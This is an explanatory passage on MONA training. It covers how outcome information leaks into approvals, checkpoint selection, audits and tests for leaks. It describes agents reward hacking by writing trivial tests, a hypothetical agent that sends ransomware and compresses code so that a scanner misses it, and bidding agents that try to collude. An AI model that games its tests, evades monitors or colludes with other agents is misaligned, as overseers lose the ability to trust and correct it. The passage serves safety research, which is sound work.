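In the coding example, a rubric starts by scoring thorough tests 0.1 higher than trivial ones. Each round, the developers compare two versions of the rubric, one with this lead 0.02 larger and one with it 0.02 smaller. Because the agents still explore, they write trivial tests slightly more often under the version with the smaller lead, and so pass more of their own tests. The developers therefore keep that version. After five rounds the two kinds of test score the same, and after the sixth, trivial tests score higher. The developers' six choices convey at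 most 6 bits, and no approver has seen a test result. In practice, noise would reverse some of the choices, so the drift would take longer.

Choosing checkpoints can work much faster. Suppose 5 percent of an agent's checkpoints hack, independently of one another, and those that do earn more observed reward than any honest one. A developer who picks a checkpoint at random gets a hacking agent 5 percent of the time. One who picks the best of 20 by observed reward gets a hacking agent whenever there is at least one among them, which has a probability of

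$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

If training then continues from the chosen checkpoint, the next round starts with an agent that already hacks.

Published experiments involve selection too. For the language-model tasks, Farquhar and colleagues chose training settings that worked for both methods, but did not tune them toward a particular quantity. In the gridworld run that started from a hacking policy, they chose the best of three trials by observed reward. This would have favored a trial that kept hacking, so the choice makes their result more convincing.

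Developers can reduce this kind of leak by limiting the number of candidates and choosing among them with a measure the agent cannot influence. If the developers in the rubric example had used hidden tests, the same six rounds would have increased the lead of thorough tests from 0.1 to 0.22.

### Outcomes used only for auditing

Developers can learn from an outcome without training on it. In the test-writing experiment, the held-out tests that exposed the worse code played no part in training. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah note in *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* that a MONA agent often scores lower on the training reward, and that developers may need a high-quality evaluation of this kind to see its advantage.

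An audit is useful only if it can change a decision, so it always passes on a little information. Suppose 20 percent of newly trained agents hack, and an audit misses a tenth of those. The developers train separate agents until one passes. The chance that this agent hacks is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.1}{0.2\times0.1+0.8\times1}\approx 0.024$$

assuming that every honest agent passes. The audit has cut the risk from 20 percent to 2.4 percent. This works because no agent received a reward for passing. If the developers used the audit as a training signal, agents would learn the kinds of hacks it misses, and the miss rate would no longer be a tenth.

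Farquhar and colleagues give an example of an agent that earns money by using a computer. It discovers that it can email ransomware, but a scanner for outgoing code catches the ransomware. An agent ordinarily trained against the scanner might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to compress the code, because the approver would not consider the compressed version more useful. This would be true even if the approver had never thought about compression.

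The researchers compare training against a weak monitor to selecting for bacteria that resist an antibiotic, and note that gradient descent is usually more efficient than evolution. Developers can keep an audit effective by withholding its detailed results from whoever adjusts the training, and by using a fresh audit after each major change. Otherwise, repeated rounds of fixing and retesting would turn the audit into another form of selection.

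### Checking an approver for leaks

A leak check can hold an action fixed, change its consequences, and see whether the approval changes. For one step, with state s and action a, the size of the leak is

$$\Delta(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r^A\mid s,a,\text{good ending}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[r^A\mid s,a,\text{bad ending}\big]$$

In the coding task, a developer would pair one set of tests with two endings, one where the code passes every test and one where it passes none. Separate approvers would then rate the tests for each ending, with that ending included in the record that the scoring system normally uses. If the approvers cannot see the ending, the average ratings for the two endings should match.

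The check has to cover the whole scoring process, including any written diagnoses, deleted steps or scaling of scores by later results. The developer should therefore compare the final numbers used to train the agent and the steps that remain in the data.

The closest precedent for an AI agent is the test that changed nationality in the loan applications, but it changed what the agent saw rather than what its action led to. Experiments on outcome bias are closer to the check's design because they give people the same decision with different results. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2, a developer would need about 250 ratings per ending to detect a shift of 0.05, at the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. Detecting a shift of 0.2 would take about 16 per ending.

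A critic would pass this check even if it had learned everything about the outcome. Its score depends only on the state and action, so changing the ending of the present attempt doesn't change the score. To find leaks from past outcomes, the developer has to change the consequences in the training data and refit the critic. In the coding example, the developer could swap the code rewards that followed the two kinds of test. The refitted critic would then value the state after trivial tests at 0.5 instead of 1. The same method works for process reward models and for approvers chosen by results, although repeating a selection process would take a lot of resources.

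A positive result shows that outcomes affect approval, but not that they do harm. Results from hidden tests would also produce a large Δ, so the developer still has to ask whether the agent can exploit the measure.

Watching for hacks is a poor substitute for this check, because an incentive can exist without the agent learning to act on it. *MONA Three Month Later* reports that in early versions of the test-writing task, the model rarely tried to hack, and both MONA and ordinary training produced safe agents. Farquhar and colleagues had a related problem with a third language-model environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent was willing to pay more than the other in exactly half of the auctions, so both could profit by taking turns to win at very low prices, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to do this. The agents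 tried several ways of coordinating, such as opening with a bid of 0.0001 when their limit was high and 0.01 when it was low. But they settled into ordinary competitive bidding, as they did under MONA, probably because of problems with the training setup. Their final behavior therefore gave no sign of the incentive to coordinate.

### What withholding information costs

Approvers make mistakes, and outcomes can correct them. Suppose the approver's ratings of the two kinds of test contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. These errors are lasting misjudgments, so more training doesn't average them out. The table shows how often trivial tests would score higher, and the average share of hidden tests the resulting code would pass.

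| Score for the agent's tests | Trivial tests come out ahead | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval alone | 36% | 42% |
| Approval plus the result on the agent's own tests | 92% | 14% |
| Approval plus the result on hidden tests | 2% | 59% |

Withholding the flawed result triples the share of hidden tests passed here, but withholding a sound result lowers performance by 17 percentage points. A rule that withholds every outcome from the approver therefore reduces performance wherever a trustworthy measure exists.

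Evidence from trained agents is mixed. Uesato and colleagues found almost no loss in performance in math. In Liu and colleagues' tasks, however, a teacher that saw only the tool's immediate reply produced less than half of the full method's gain.

MONA agents can still become better than the models that supervise them. A commenter on *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* suggested comparing a MONA agent with an overseer that chooses each action itself. One of the researchers replied that the loan experiment roughly makes this comparison. The agent and the monitor began as the same model, so the agent's score before training shows roughly what the overseer could do alone, and MONA training raised that score. The reply acknowledged that some of the feedback came from other sources, such as whether the loan decision was correct, so the agent did learn from outcomes at the final step.

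Ngo objects that this will not be enough for agents that have to compete with ones trained on results, because approvers cannot foresee which new strategies will work. People can judge a speech much better after hearing the audience's reaction, and a business plan after someone has tried it. If one developer withholds such information from approvers and another doesn't, the second may build the more capable agent. Ngo accepts that plans lasting years would require predictions under either method, because training cannot wait that long for a result, so the disadvantage is greatest for tasks whose results arrive within minutes or weeks.

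Many tasks of that length also have results that developers can protect from the agent, as with hidden tests for code. The choice is harder when results arrive quickly but the agent can influence them, as in sales or persuasion. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised most developers to rely on monitoring instead of MONA, but made an exception for safety properties where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. A developer in that position would have to accept a weaker agent or find a measure of success that the agent cannot influence.
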